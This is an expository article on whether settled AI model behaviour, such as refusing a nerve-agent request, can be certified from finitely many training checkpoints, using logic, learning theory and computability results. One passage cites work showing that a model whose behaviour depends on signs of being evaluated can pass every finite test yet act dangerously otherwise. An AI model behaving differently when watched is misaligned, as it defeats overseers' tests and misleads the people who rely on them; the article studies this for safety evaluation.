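# Can convergence of model behaviour be certified from finitely many training checkpoints?

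## What it means for behaviour to settle, and what a checkpoint shows

The behaviour of an AI model converges, or settles, when further training no longer changes how it responds to some fixed test. Developers train large language models over hundreds of thousands of steps and test them only at intervals, so a good result on one test may not last. A certificate of convergence would guarantee, after finitely many tests, that the result will last. Whether such a guarantee is possible is partly a question about neural networks, but much of it belongs to mathematical logic. Researchers there had spent decades before language models existed studying the more general problem of what a finite number of terms can reveal about an infinite sequence.

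A developer might want a chatbot to refuse a particular request for instructions on making a nerve agent. Every 1,000 training steps, the developer saves a copy of the model, gives it the request and records whether it refuses. By step 20,000 the model has refused in fifteen consecutive tests, and the developer wants to know whether it will keep refusing as training continues.

### Steps, checkpoints and scores

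A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. At each step of training, an algorithm called an optimizer takes a batch of text and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the model predict that text better. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, write θ_t for all of a model's weights after t optimizer updates. They saved their model at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. The early checkpoints are close together because behaviour changes quickly then, and the later ones are further apart because saving every step would have taken too much computing and storage. This spacing is sensible for studying how abilities emerge, but it makes it harder to show that behaviour has stopped changing,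 because the tests are sparsest late in training, when that question arises.

Models released for research have the same gaps. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) counts 154 public checkpoints for each model in the open Pythia family: step 0, ten steps from 1 to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. SmolLM3, another open model, has one every 40,000 steps. The first training stage of the open model Olmo 3 runs to step 1,413,814, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 21 checkpoints from it.

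An evaluation is a fixed procedure that takes a checkpoint and returns a result. Manna and colleagues, for instance, tested their checkpoints on 67 categories of English grammar, with 1,000 pairs of sentences in each category. One sentence of each pair was grammatical and the other was not, and they counted a pair as correct if the model found the grammatical sentence more probable. The share of correct pairs in a category then gives the checkpoint one number for that category. Any number between 0 and 1 that a fixed evaluation gives a checkpoint is a behaviour score. In the example, the developer could draw 100 replies to the harmful request, always with the same settings, and take the share that are refusals. A score of at least 0.95 is a pass. Suppose the results look like this:

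| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | each test from 7,000 to 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Verdict | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The score depends on the evaluation as well as on the model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports running 91,090 replies to harmful prompts through both a refusal detector and Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The two disagreed on 9,653 replies, a little over one in ten. Both can be right, since a reply can fail to refuse and still contain nothing dangerous. So behaviour can only be said to settle relative to a particular test.

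The verdict sequence is the series of passes and fails the model would receive if the developer tested it at every training step. In the example, the developer has seen 20 of the first 20,000 verdicts and none of the later ones, so an unseen fail could lie between steps 6,000 and 7,000 or after step 20,000. The sequence is idealised as endless because, although every real run stops, the developer could always train further.

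A claim that behaviour has settled has to specify the further training it covers, because settling for the rest of pretraining is very different from settling whatever the developer does next. Developers usually train in stages, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes separate data and methods for pretraining on broad text, midtraining on more specialised text, extending the length of text the model can handle, and post-training. *How2Everything* (2026) scores many checkpoints of the OLMo models on one benchmark of practical instructions. The smallest OLMo-2 model scored 1.51 at step 1,140,000, 1.49 at step 1,530,000 and 1.59 at the end of pretraining, which looks flat, but it scored 6.39 after midtraining. Refusal can shift even more sharply between stages. On 60 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that an OLMo base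 model refused little, while all four of the later checkpoints tested refused nearly everything.

A checkpoint is also a poor guide to how the model would have turned out if the developer had planned to stop there. Developers usually vary the size of the weight updates on a schedule that runs to the planned end of training. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken partway through a run of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) did consistently worse than models that had completed a full schedule on the same amount of data, either 20 or 40 billion tokens. A checkpoint's score therefore describes only one run at one step, and any conclusion about other runs or steps is an inference.

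### Whether, on what, and when

The mathematical idea behind settling is the limit. A sequence of scores has the limit L if, for any positive tolerance, all the scores from some step on lie within that tolerance of L. The scores need never equal L.

Whether behaviour settles, what it settles on, and whether it has settled yet are separate questions, and an answer to one can leave the others open. Suppose the developer keeps a record of the highest score so far. The record never falls, and with 100 replies per test it can rise at most 100 times, so it must eventually settle. The developer still wouldn't know its final value or whether the last rise has already happened. If a theorem guaranteed only finitely many fails in the verdict sequence, the developer would know that behaviour settles on passing, but the last fail could still lie ahead, at step 50,000 or step 5 million.

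In practice, the developer mostly wants to know whether behaviour has settled yet. A certificate is the output of a procedure that stops after finitely many checkpoints and returns "settled" only when behaviour has settled. The rule "return 'settled' after fifteen passes in a row" does not produce certificates, because a fail can follow fifteen passes. A procedure that never returned "settled" would avoid all such errors but be useless, so a good procedure must also return "settled" in at least some of the cases where behaviour has settled.

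A known modulus of convergence would make certificates possible. This function gives, for each tolerance, a step after which the sequence stays within that tolerance of its limit. Suppose someone had proved that the developer's score at step t is never further than 2,000/t from its limit. For a tolerance of 0.01, the modulus gives step 200,000. If the score there is still 0.98, the limit lies between 0.97 and 0.99. Every later score lies within 0.01 of that limit, so none can fall below 0.96 and every later verdict is a pass. At step 20,000, the same bound allows an error of 0.1, so the limit could be as low as 0.88, well under the pass mark. The fifteen passes would therefore not have been enough even with the proof. Every convergent sequence has a modulus, but it is difficult to find one and prove that it is correct.

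### The claims and their quantifiers

Logicians compare claims like these by their quantifiers, "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). Here v(t) is the verdict at step t, and s(t) is the score at that step.

The simplest claim is that the model passes from some named step on, such as step 6,000:

∀t ≥ 6,000: v(t) = pass

The claim is that the verdict is a pass at every step t from 6,000 onwards. A fail at step 30,000, for example, would refute it, but no finite number of passes can verify it.

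Eventual stability is the property that, from some step on, every verdict is a pass, without any commitment as to which step:

∃N ∀t ≥ N: v(t) = pass

Behaviour settles if there is a step N such that the verdict is a pass at every step from N onwards. Because N isn't fixed in advance, a fail can't show that behaviour never settles. A fail at step 30,000 rules out N = 6,000 but not N = 30,001, and any later fail likewise leaves larger values of N possible.

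Convergence of the score needs one more quantifier:

∀ε > 0 ∃N ∀m, n ≥ N: |s(m) − s(n)| ≤ ε

The scores settle if, for every tolerance ε, there is a step N such that any two scores from step N onwards differ by at most ε. This definition is convenient because it doesn't refer to the limit, which the developer doesn't know. A sequence of real numbers satisfies it exactly when the sequence has a limit.

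Either of the last two properties can hold without the other. A score could converge to the pass mark of 0.95 while moving back and forth across it, so that the verdicts never stopped changing. A score could also vary between 0.96 and 1 without converging, and every verdict would be a pass. If the score converges to anything other than the pass mark, the verdicts settle too.

These three forms have standard places in the arithmetical hierarchy, a classification of claims by their quantifiers. Π marks a claim that begins with "for all", Σ marks one that begins with "there is", and the number counts the alternating quantifiers. Neighbouring quantifiers of the same type count as one, so "for all m, n" adds only one to the count (*arithmetical hierarchy*, an entry on the forum LessWrong). "All passes from step 6,000 on" is Π1, eventual stability is Σ2 and convergence is Π3. Kihara (2024), in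 *The Arithmetical Hierarchy*, gives the same forms for "all but finitely many" and for convergence, with the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in place of ε, and notes that convergence of a sequence of fractions is Π3-complete. "Complete" means that every other claim of that level can be translated into a claim of this kind, so rewording it can't bring it down a level. *Descriptive properties of the type of an irrational number* (2023) works through the matching example for Σ2, the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s with only finitely many 1s, which corresponds to eventual stability if 1 stands for a fail and 0 for a pass.

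The developer's score is a share of 100 replies, so it can take only 101 values, and two scores that differ by less than 0.01 are equal. Convergence therefore means that the score is constant from some step on, which is a Σ2 claim. The Π3 form matters for scores that can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, such as the probability that the model assigns to a refusal.

Each added quantifier makes a claim harder to settle, and the halting problem gives a way to measure how much harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a Turing machine as an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states and an endless tape of squares. At each move it reads the symbol on one square, and that symbol and its current state determine what it writes there, which way it shifts by one square and which state it enters next. It has unlimited memory and time, and most computer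 scientists accept that it can compute anything that any computer can. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm does this correctly for all programs. The usual proof starts by supposing that such an algorithm exists. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses the algorithm to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if it stops and stopping if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is a contradiction. The proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but for many particular programs the answer is easy to prove.

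A hypothetical device that answers every halting question would let a developer who has the training program decide the Π1 claim. The developer would write a program that trains the model, tests it at every step from 6,000 on and stops at the first fail, then ask the device whether that program ever stops. For eventual stability, the developer could ask the same question with testing starting from step N, for N = 1, N = 2 and so on, until some N works. This search ends if the claim is true but goes on forever if it is false. For convergence in its full Π3 form, the device is not enough in general to confirm a true claim or refute a false one, because each tolerance needs its own search.

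### Two kinds of evaluator

The developer in that thought experiment had the training program, but not every evaluator does. An outside auditor may see only test results like those in the table above, perhaps with more columns. A second evaluator, typically inside the company, also has the training code, the data and the random seed, the number from which the program generates random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In principle, these determine the whole verdict sequence, so the second evaluator can learn the verdict at step 6,500 by retraining the model up to that step and testing it.

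In practice, a seed is not quite enough to repeat a training run exactly. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), training is repeatable with care on one kind of machine with one version of the software, but exact repetition generally fails across different processors or software versions. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that computers round after every addition, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the sum, and different chips use different orders. Different chips can also produce different random numbers from the same seed. The team fixed the order of every sum, computed each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model this way. They released a checkpoint for every 100 steps, along with software that replays any single step on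 ordinary hardware and checks that the result matches to the last bit. Replaying the entire run on one machine is still infeasible, so they propose that many auditors each check a few steps.

Other open projects give outsiders some of the same access. *SwaFlow* (2026) comes with 386 full training states. Anyone can test these states, resume training from any of them, and regenerate the data behind any step. An evaluator can therefore rerun training between steps 6,000 and 7,000, and continue past step 20,000 for as long as the computing budget lasts. The auditor with the table has to allow for every continuation that fits the twenty results, but the evaluator has the code, data and seed, which determine a single continuation. It is still an open question whether anyone can work out how that continuation goes without running it forever.

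## The view that test results alone can never establish a limit

An auditor who sees only test results can't certify that behaviour has settled, however many results come in. This argument doesn't depend on any facts about neural networks. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold worked out its main ideas in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly and others have since built on them in a field called formal learning theory. Researchers in this field take a question and a set of possible infinite data sequences, and ask whether any method would reach the right answer on all of them.

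### Why no run of passes is enough

Suppose the auditor sees the verdict at every training step, which is more than any real auditor sees. After step 20,000, the verdicts could all be passes, or they could all be fails. Both continuations fit everything the auditor has seen so far, but behaviour settles on passing only in the first. If the auditor returns "settled" at step 20,000, that answer is wrong for the second.

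The same argument works for any number in place of 20,000 and any pattern of verdicts so far. Any procedure that returns "settled" after some finite series is wrong about at least one sequence that begins with that series. If every sequence is possible, a procedure can avoid this mistake only by never returning "settled", which makes it useless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) makes this precise by calling a hypothesis verifiable if, whenever it is true, finitely many observations eventually rule out every alternative, and refutable if, whenever it is false, finitely many observations eventually rule it out. "All ravens are black" is refutable, because one white raven disproves it, but it isn't verifiable, because the next raven could always be white. "Every verdict from step 6,000 on is a pass" is likewise refutable but not verifiable.

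No finite series of verdicts can verify eventual stability, because endless fails could follow, and none can refute it, even after 20,000 fails in a row, because endless passes could follow. The encyclopedia gives a comparable example, the hypothesis that all but finitely many swans are white. An ornithologist who has seen 100 white swans and 50 black ones can treat the black swans as the exceptions, but a rival who thinks that all but finitely many swans are black can treat the white ones as the exceptions.

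Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, give a general test for verifiability. They treat each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s as a possible world, and a hypothesis as the set of worlds in which it is true. A hypothesis is verifiable exactly when every world in it has a finite opening stretch shared only by worlds in the hypothesis. "There is at least one fail" meets this condition, because every world that shares the stretch through the first fail also contains a fail. Eventual stability does not, because it depends entirely on what comes after any finite opening stretch.

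Even an auditor who accepts a 1% risk of error faces this problem. Suppose a procedure makes some random choices and, if the model keeps passing, has a 90% chance of returning "settled" by step 20,000. A model that passes until step 20,000 and fails only afterwards produces the same data up to that step, so the procedure again has a 90% chance of returning "settled", this time wrongly. In the worst case, the chance of a false certificate is at least as high as the chance of a true one. Genin and Kelly describe a similar limit in statistics. For any workable test of whether a coin is exactly fair, some unfair coins are so close to fair that the test rejects them hardly more often than it rejects a fair one.

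To promise a 1% risk, the auditor would have to assume something about how likely the various continuations are. Statisticians often assume that observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. That assumption poorly describes checkpoints from a single run, since training produces each set of weights by updating the one before.

### What the gaps between checkpoints hide

The real auditor sees only every thousandth verdict. Suppose the model fails from step 12,300 to step 12,700 and then recovers. The checkpoints at 12,000 and 13,000 both pass, so the auditor's table is the same as it would be without those failures. The auditor can't even refute the false claim that every verdict from step 6,000 on is a pass.

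Now suppose the same thing happens between every pair of later checkpoints, forever. Behaviour never settles, but every checkpoint passes. A mistaken auditor would eventually see a failure if every step were tested, but testing only the checkpoints will never reveal one, even if more are added on the same schedule. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2016) illustrates the problem with a toy world of four possible states and two observable properties. Two of the states have exactly the same properties, so no learning method can ever distinguish them.

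A single brief failure between checkpoints is plausible, although an endless series of failures that all fall between checkpoints is far-fetched. Test results at fixed checkpoints therefore support conclusions only about the steps tested, unless the auditor has another reason to think behaviour doesn't change abruptly between them. To set this problem aside, the arguments below assume that the auditor has a verdict at every step. They apply equally to a claim about the tested steps alone.

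### A rule that is right in the end

If an auditor can't get a certificate, they can aim for something weaker. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem "in the limit" if, after some finite point, all its guesses are correct and the same. It doesn't have to indicate when it has reached that point.

Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, split this standard in two. A method verifies a hypothesis in the limit if its answer eventually stays "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the answer may eventually stay "false" or keep switching forever. A method refutes a hypothesis in the limit if its answer eventually stays "false" exactly when the hypothesis is false. It decides the hypothesis in the limit if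 it does both.

A simple rule verifies eventual stability in the limit. It returns "settled" when the latest verdict is a pass and "not settled" when it is a fail. If behaviour is eventually stable, the fails stop at some point, and the rule returns "settled" at every step after that. If behaviour isn't eventually stable, fails keep occurring, and the rule returns "not settled" at each one.

On the developer's table, the rule returns "settled" at step 4,000, withdraws it at 5,000 and returns it again from 6,000 on. If no later checkpoint fails, the rule has already reached its final answer, but the auditor cannot know that. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

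The auditor also can't use the limit standard to decide how long to wait. A rule that returns "settled" only after fifteen passes in a row also gives the right answer eventually, as does one that requires a million. The encyclopedia reports a similar longstanding criticism, that convergence in the long run is compatible with any behaviour in the short run.

Learning theorists have responded by also counting changes of mind, the times a method replaces one definite answer with another. For the claim that every verdict from step 6,000 on is a pass, a method needs at most one change if it starts with "true" and switches to "false" at the first fail. A method that answers "false" while the model is still passing may need two, because it must eventually switch to "true" if the passes continue, and a later fail would force it to switch back. Needing fewer changes is a good reason to prefer one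 guess to another, but it doesn't make the guess more likely to be correct. For eventual stability, there is no limit on the number of changes, because runs of passes and fails can alternate any number of times.

### Why no rule is right in both directions

The simple rule has a weakness. If passes and fails alternate forever, it switches forever and never ends on "not settled". The auditor might hope for a cleverer rule that ends on "settled" when behaviour is eventually stable and on "not settled" when it isn't. No such rule exists. Given any candidate, someone could construct a sequence that defeats it:

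1. Give the rule passes until it returns "settled". It must do so at some point, because passes forever would be an eventually stable sequence.
2. Then give it a fail, a pass, a fail, a pass and so on, until it returns "not settled". It must do this too, because a sequence that alternates forever is not eventually stable.
3. Go back to step 1 and repeat.

If the rule ever gets stuck at step 1 or step 2, it is wrong about the sequence it receives. If it never gets stuck, the full sequence contains infinitely many fails, so the correct final answer is "not settled". But the rule returns "settled" infinitely many times and never reaches a final answer.

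This is a diagonal argument, like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, but it assumes no limit on the rule's computing power. Even a rule with access to a device that answers every halting question would fail, because it would lack data. The argument constructs a sequence to defeat one particular rule, and one can doubt that a real training run would behave that way. But the auditor needs grounds beyond the verdicts to rule that behaviour out.

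The possibilities for a few claims about the verdicts are as follows:

| Claim | After finitely many verdicts | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Every verdict from step 6,000 on is a pass | refutable | decidable |
| At least one verdict after step 6,000 is a fail | verifiable | decidable |
| From some step on, every verdict is a pass (eventual stability) | neither | verifiable |
| There are infinitely many fails | neither | refutable |

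These entries follow the arithmetical hierarchy. For computable methods, Kelly and Schulte match Σ1 claims with those verifiable with certainty and Π1 claims with those refutable with certainty. One level up, Σ2 claims are verifiable in the limit and Π2 claims are refutable in the limit. They credit this correspondence to Gold and Putnam. The correspondence means that no method can do better than the simple rule on a Σ2 claim like eventual stability.

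### Putnam's trial-and-error predicates

Putnam started from a problem in logic. An ordinary decision procedure stops and gives an answer. Putnam (1961), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski's*, a report for New York University, asked what would happen if the procedure could change its answer any finite number of times, and nobody had to be able to tell when it had finished. Putnam compared trusting the latest answer to "Humean induction", after the philosopher David Hume. Someone who always trusts the latest answer will make finitely many mistakes and then be right, but will never be sure of being right. The published version, *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965), appeared in the same issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* as Gold's paper.

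A predicate is a property that each number either has or lacks. Putnam called P a trial-and-error predicate if there is a computable function f that gives a yth guess about x, for y = 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that:

P(x) is true ⇔ f(x, y) = 1 for all sufficiently large y

P(x) is false ⇔ f(x, y) = 0 for all sufficiently large y

Logicians now also call such predicates limit computable. The halting problem, where x is the code number of a program, is an example. The procedure runs the program and outputs "never stops" until the program stops, then switches to "stops". The output changes at most once, although no algorithm can decide the question in the ordinary sense.

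Putnam's first theorem is that the trial-and-error predicates are exactly those that are both Σ2 and Π2, a class called Δ2. The proof that every trial-and-error predicate is Δ2 is short. If the guesses are certain to settle on a final value, "the final value is yes" is equivalent to "from some guess on, every guess is yes", which is Σ2, and to "after every guess, there is a later yes", which is Π2.

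For the other direction, suppose that P(x) and its negation both have the form "there is an a such that, for all b, …". A program can list the candidate values of a for both statements together and test them against more and more values of b. At each stage, it guesses that the true statement is the one whose candidate comes first among those not yet refuted. The true statement has at least one candidate that no b refutes, while every candidate for the false one is eventually refuted. The first candidate on the list that is never refuted therefore belongs to the true statement, and once the program has refuted every candidate before it, the guess stays correct.

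Putnam also pointed out that these are exactly the predicates that a program could decide if it had a device that answers halting questions. Eventual stability is not one of them, as the diagonal argument shows for an auditor who sees only verdicts.

A second limit would be enough to decide eventual stability, however. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that repeating Gold's limit operation produces every level of the hierarchy above the first. For the first limit, the auditor fixes a step N and checks whether every verdict from step N to step T is a pass, as T grows. The answer changes at most once, from yes to no. The second limit is taken over the final answers for N = 1, N = 2 and so on. These also change at most once, from no to yes, and they settle on yes exactly when behaviour is eventually stable. But the auditor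 would need to see an infinite series of verdicts to get the final answer for N = 1, and then do the same for every other N.

### What a limit on changes of mind is worth

Putnam noted that it is obviously better to know that a procedure will change its answer at most k times, where k is the same for every input. He called predicates that have such a procedure k-trial predicates, and proved that they are the ones that can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from claims that a search can verify, such as "this program stops".

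For the simple rule, a change of mind is a change in the verdict. The developer's table shows three changes, from fail to pass at step 4,000, back to fail at 5,000, and to pass again at 6,000. If someone had proved that the verdict could change at most three times in the whole of training, that proof and the results up to step 6,000 would together certify that the verdict stays at pass, and the fourteen later passes would add nothing. The certificate would also cover the gaps between checkpoints, since a brief unseen failure would require two more changes.

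If the proved limit were five, the fifteen passes would not establish the final verdict, because two changes would remain and either could come at any time. A limit of four would be worse for a developer hoping to certify good behaviour, because the verdicts began with a fail and a fourth change would return them to a fail. Only then would the auditor know the final verdict. In general, a known limit of k changes gives certainty only once all k have happened, and if a model settles early, they may never all happen. Mathematicians use a similar limit for scores, called a fluctuation bound, which restricts how many times the scores can still move by more than a given amount.

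### Whether this is only Hume's problem

An obvious objection is that this is just the problem of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* traces the problem to Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and illustrates it with bread. People expect the next loaf to nourish them because bread has done so in the past, although no finite number of loaves verifies that it always will. If the argument about continuations were a good reason to distrust a model that has passed fifteen tests, it would seem to be an equally good reason to distrust every law of physics and every safety certificate for a bridge.

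Carnegie Mellon University's page *Computational Epistemology* treats "bread will never cease to nourish" and "this computation will never halt" as the same kind of claim, refutable but not verifiable. In *Uncomputability*, Kelly (2003) recommends the same attitude to both: treat inquiry as an unending process that converges to the truth without any signal that it has arrived. For Kelly, a procedure is justified by a proof that no other method could do better, and this also justifies scientists in reversing their opinions as experience grows. That is a good defence of science, which can tolerate reversals. It is less help to a developer who wants to stop testing, because the reversal might come only after the model has explained to someone how to make a nerve agent.

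Philosophers disagree about whether formal learning theory answers Hume. Steel (2010), in *What If the Principle of Induction Is Normative?*, argues that it does. Steel calls a method logically reliable if it is sure to settle eventually on the truth for every data sequence "that is possible given what we know", and tries to show that simple generalisation from experience is necessary and sufficient for this. Howson (2011), in *No answer to Hume*, calls the argument fallacious and maintains that formal learning theory can't, even in principle, rebut Hume's claim that every justification of induction begs the question. The auditor doesn't need to take sides, because fifteen passes wouldn't certify convergence on either view. Steel's phrase "given what we know" matters more in practice.

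People know more about bread than how many loaves have nourished them. Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, argues that inductive inferences are justified by facts rather than by universal rules of reasoning. On this account, confidence in the next loaf would rest on facts about flour and digestion. The argument about continuations therefore doesn't undermine science, but it shows that scientists rely on more than their lists of results. An auditor who wants to certify a model likewise needs facts about training that could justify inferring its later behaviour from the checkpoints tested.

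The theory shows how much each assumption would contribute. Suppose the auditor may assume only that the verdicts eventually settle on passing or failing. This excludes the sequence from the diagonal argument, and the simple rule then decides the question in the limit, as some rules do for the swans if one of the two hypotheses must be true. But it gives no certificate, because the verdicts could settle on failing after any number of passes. Assuming that the verdict changes at most three times gives a certificate at step 6,000 in the example. Assuming that the last change comes by step 10,000 also gives one, but only when the auditor sees the pass at that step. An assumption can support a certificate only if, given some finite list of results, it rules out every continuation with another fail.

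Safety researchers also need assumptions to predict how a finished model will behave in new situations. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called an object "grue" if it was green and examined before some date, or blue and not examined by then. Every green emerald examined before the date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The paper defines "saferous" as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, the training examples fit "saferous" as well as "safe". Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a model's behaviour can depend on signs that someone is evaluating it, good results on a finite set of tests show only that it belongs to a class of models that would all have produced those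 results.

People who write safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, often have to reason from past results anyway. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), developers infer that a language model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions that people have used safely for over a year. The paper warns that such inferences can't guarantee future behaviour. Stronger premises support firmer conclusions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that if an AI system is competent and chooses optimally, its past behaviour narrows what it will do in a new environment to a range of possibilities, though usually not to a single one.

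The auditor still has to find out whether an assumption is true, which can be difficult. Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, examines the Vapnik–Chervonenkis theorem, a statistical result that some philosophers have used to justify learning from samples. Zhao shows that no general computation can determine whether the theorem provides that justification in a given situation. Test results could refute the assumption that the verdict changes at most three times, by showing a fourth change, but no number of passes could verify it, because it too is a claim about verdicts that nobody has seen. Support for it would have to come from knowledge of how the model is trained, and the most complete source of that knowledge is the training program, which this auditor doesn't have.

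## Why knowing the training program does not tell you when to stop

The evaluator inside the company has the training program and can compute any verdict, even the one at step 5 million, by training the model that far and running the test. Suppose someone has also proved that the verdicts eventually settle on passing. The evaluator then needs only the step of the last fail, and it seems that a careful enough study of the program should reveal it.

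For many training programs, you can work out from the program when to stop. But no method works for every program, even though the program determines every checkpoint. In 1949 the logician Ernst Specker described a convergent sequence that a program can compute term by term, although no program can work out how many terms it takes to get within any given distance of the limit.

### The limit lemma

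Shoenfield's limit lemma is closely related to Putnam's theorem on trial-and-error predicates. *Learning and Computing in the Limit* (Terwijn, 2002) gives the lemma for sets of whole numbers, stating that the limit computable sets are exactly the Δ2 sets. By a theorem of Emil Post, these are also the sets that a program could decide if it had a device that solved the halting problem. Gold wrote about limit computability a few years after Shoenfield, apparently unaware of his work.

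A halting device and a settling series of guesses are equally powerful. An evaluator with the device can find the final guess by asking whether any later guess differs from the first, then whether any later guess differs from the second, and so on. Because the guesses settle, the answer is eventually no, and the guess being checked at that point is the final one.

Conversely, suppose a program decides a set by querying the device. We can replace the device with an approximation that runs the queried program for s steps and returns "stops" if it has stopped by then and "never stops" otherwise. We also run the deciding program for s steps and guess "no" if it hasn't finished. Some of the approximation's answers are wrong when s is small, but each changes at most once as s grows, and the deciding program makes only finitely many queries to decide whether a given number is in the set. So for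 large enough s, all of those answers are right and the guess stops changing.

So an evaluator who had the training program and a halting device, and who knew that the verdicts settle, could find out which way they settle and from which step. The auditor with only a table of results can't use the device this way. Terwijn points to this difference between computing and learning. In the limit lemma, a program generates the guesses, so one can ask questions about the whole series, whereas a learner's data need not come from any program.

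With a computable modulus, the evaluator wouldn't need the device. They could compute, for each number, which guess is certain to be final, so the set would be decidable in the ordinary sense. The halting problem is undecidable, so its guesses can't have a computable modulus, although the guess for each number changes at most once. A guarantee of at most one change therefore doesn't let the evaluator compute a point after which the guess can no longer change.

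### A sequence with no computable modulus

Specker turned this fact about guesses into one about ordinary convergent sequences. A version of the construction starts from a list of all Turing machines, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of which starts on a blank tape. Machine 0 has the weight 1/2, machine 1 has 1/4, machine 2 has 1/8, and in general machine i has the weight 2^−(i+1). The nth term of the sequence is the total weight of the machines that have halted so far:

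a(n) = the sum of 2^−(i+1) over every i ≤ n for which machine i halts within n steps

Anyone can compute a(n) by running machines 0 to n for n steps each and adding up the weights of those that have halted. The sequence never falls, because a machine that has halted stays halted, and it never exceeds 1, because all the weights add up to 1. It therefore converges.

Suppose that machine 0 halts at step 4, machine 2 at step 30 and machine 1 a million steps after that. Counting only these three machines, the sequence runs as follows:

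| Step n | Halted so far | a(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0 |
| 4 | machine 0 | 0.5 |
| 30 | machines 0 and 2 | 0.625 |
| 1,000,029 | machines 0 and 2 | 0.625 |
| 1,000,030 | machines 0, 1 and 2 | 0.875 |

An evaluator who stops at step 500,000 has seen almost half a million equal terms, yet the sequence is still 0.25 below its limit. The other machines in the list would change these values slightly, but those from machine 3 onwards can add at most 0.125 in total, so the late jump would still stand out.

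Suppose a program could compute a modulus for a(n), and the evaluator wants to know whether machine 1, whose weight is 0.25, ever halts. The evaluator uses the modulus to find a step N from which the sequence stays within 0.125 of its limit, then runs machine 1 for N steps. If machine 1 hasn't halted by then, it never will, because halting later would add 0.25 to the sequence, and a(N) would then be too far below the limit. In the example, any correct modulus has to give a step no earlier than 1,000,030 for this tolerance.

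The same method works for every machine. For machine i, the evaluator sets the tolerance to 2^−(i+2), half the machine's weight, and runs the machine for i steps or the number of steps the modulus gives, whichever is larger. This would solve the halting problem for every machine in the list, which no program can do. So no program computes a modulus for a(n), even though every term is a fraction that can be worked out by hand.

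For each tolerance there is a correct step, and a one-line program that prints it, but by the theorem no single program can give a correct step for every tolerance. By the same reasoning, no single method can take every training program whose verdicts settle and return a step after its last fail. A developer with one model and one pass mark needs only one such step and may well find it, but only with an argument specific to that training program.

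### Why knowing the limit does not help

No program can compute the limit of Specker's sequence to every desired accuracy. If one could, the evaluator would wait until a(n) came within the tolerance of the limit. The sequence never falls, so it would stay there, and the waiting time would be a modulus. This suggests that the evaluator can't tell when to stop because the limit is unknown. A developer often has a fair idea of the limit, for example that the refusal rate is heading for 100%.

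But the trick works only because the sequence never falls, and behaviour scores do fall. We can run all the machines side by side, giving each more and more steps, and list each machine's number when it halts, without repeats, as e(0), e(1), e(2) and so on. If the machines halt in the order 0, 2, 7, 5, 9, the sequence 2^−e(n) begins 1, 0.25, 0.008, 0.031, 0.002. It tends to 0, because only machines 0 to k can produce a term as large as 2^−k, and each appears at most once.

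The limit of this sequence is known, but no program can compute a modulus of convergence for it. If one could, the evaluator could use it to find a point N after which every term is at most half of 2^−i. If machine i halts, it contributes the term 2^−i, which is too large to come after N and so must appear by then. Reading the list up to N would therefore reveal whether machine i ever halts, which no program can decide for every i.

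Suppose the behaviour score is 1 − 2^−e(n) and the pass mark is 0.95. The score converges to 1. It falls below the pass mark only when one of machines 0 to 4 appears in the list, so there can be at most five fails in the infinite sequence. The evaluator knows the limit, knows that the model will eventually pass every test, knows the maximum number of fails, and can compute the result of any test. In the example, machines 0 and 2 have already caused two fails. If machine 1 halts after the list has grown by another billion entries, the score drops from close to 1 to 0.5 for a single test and then recovers.

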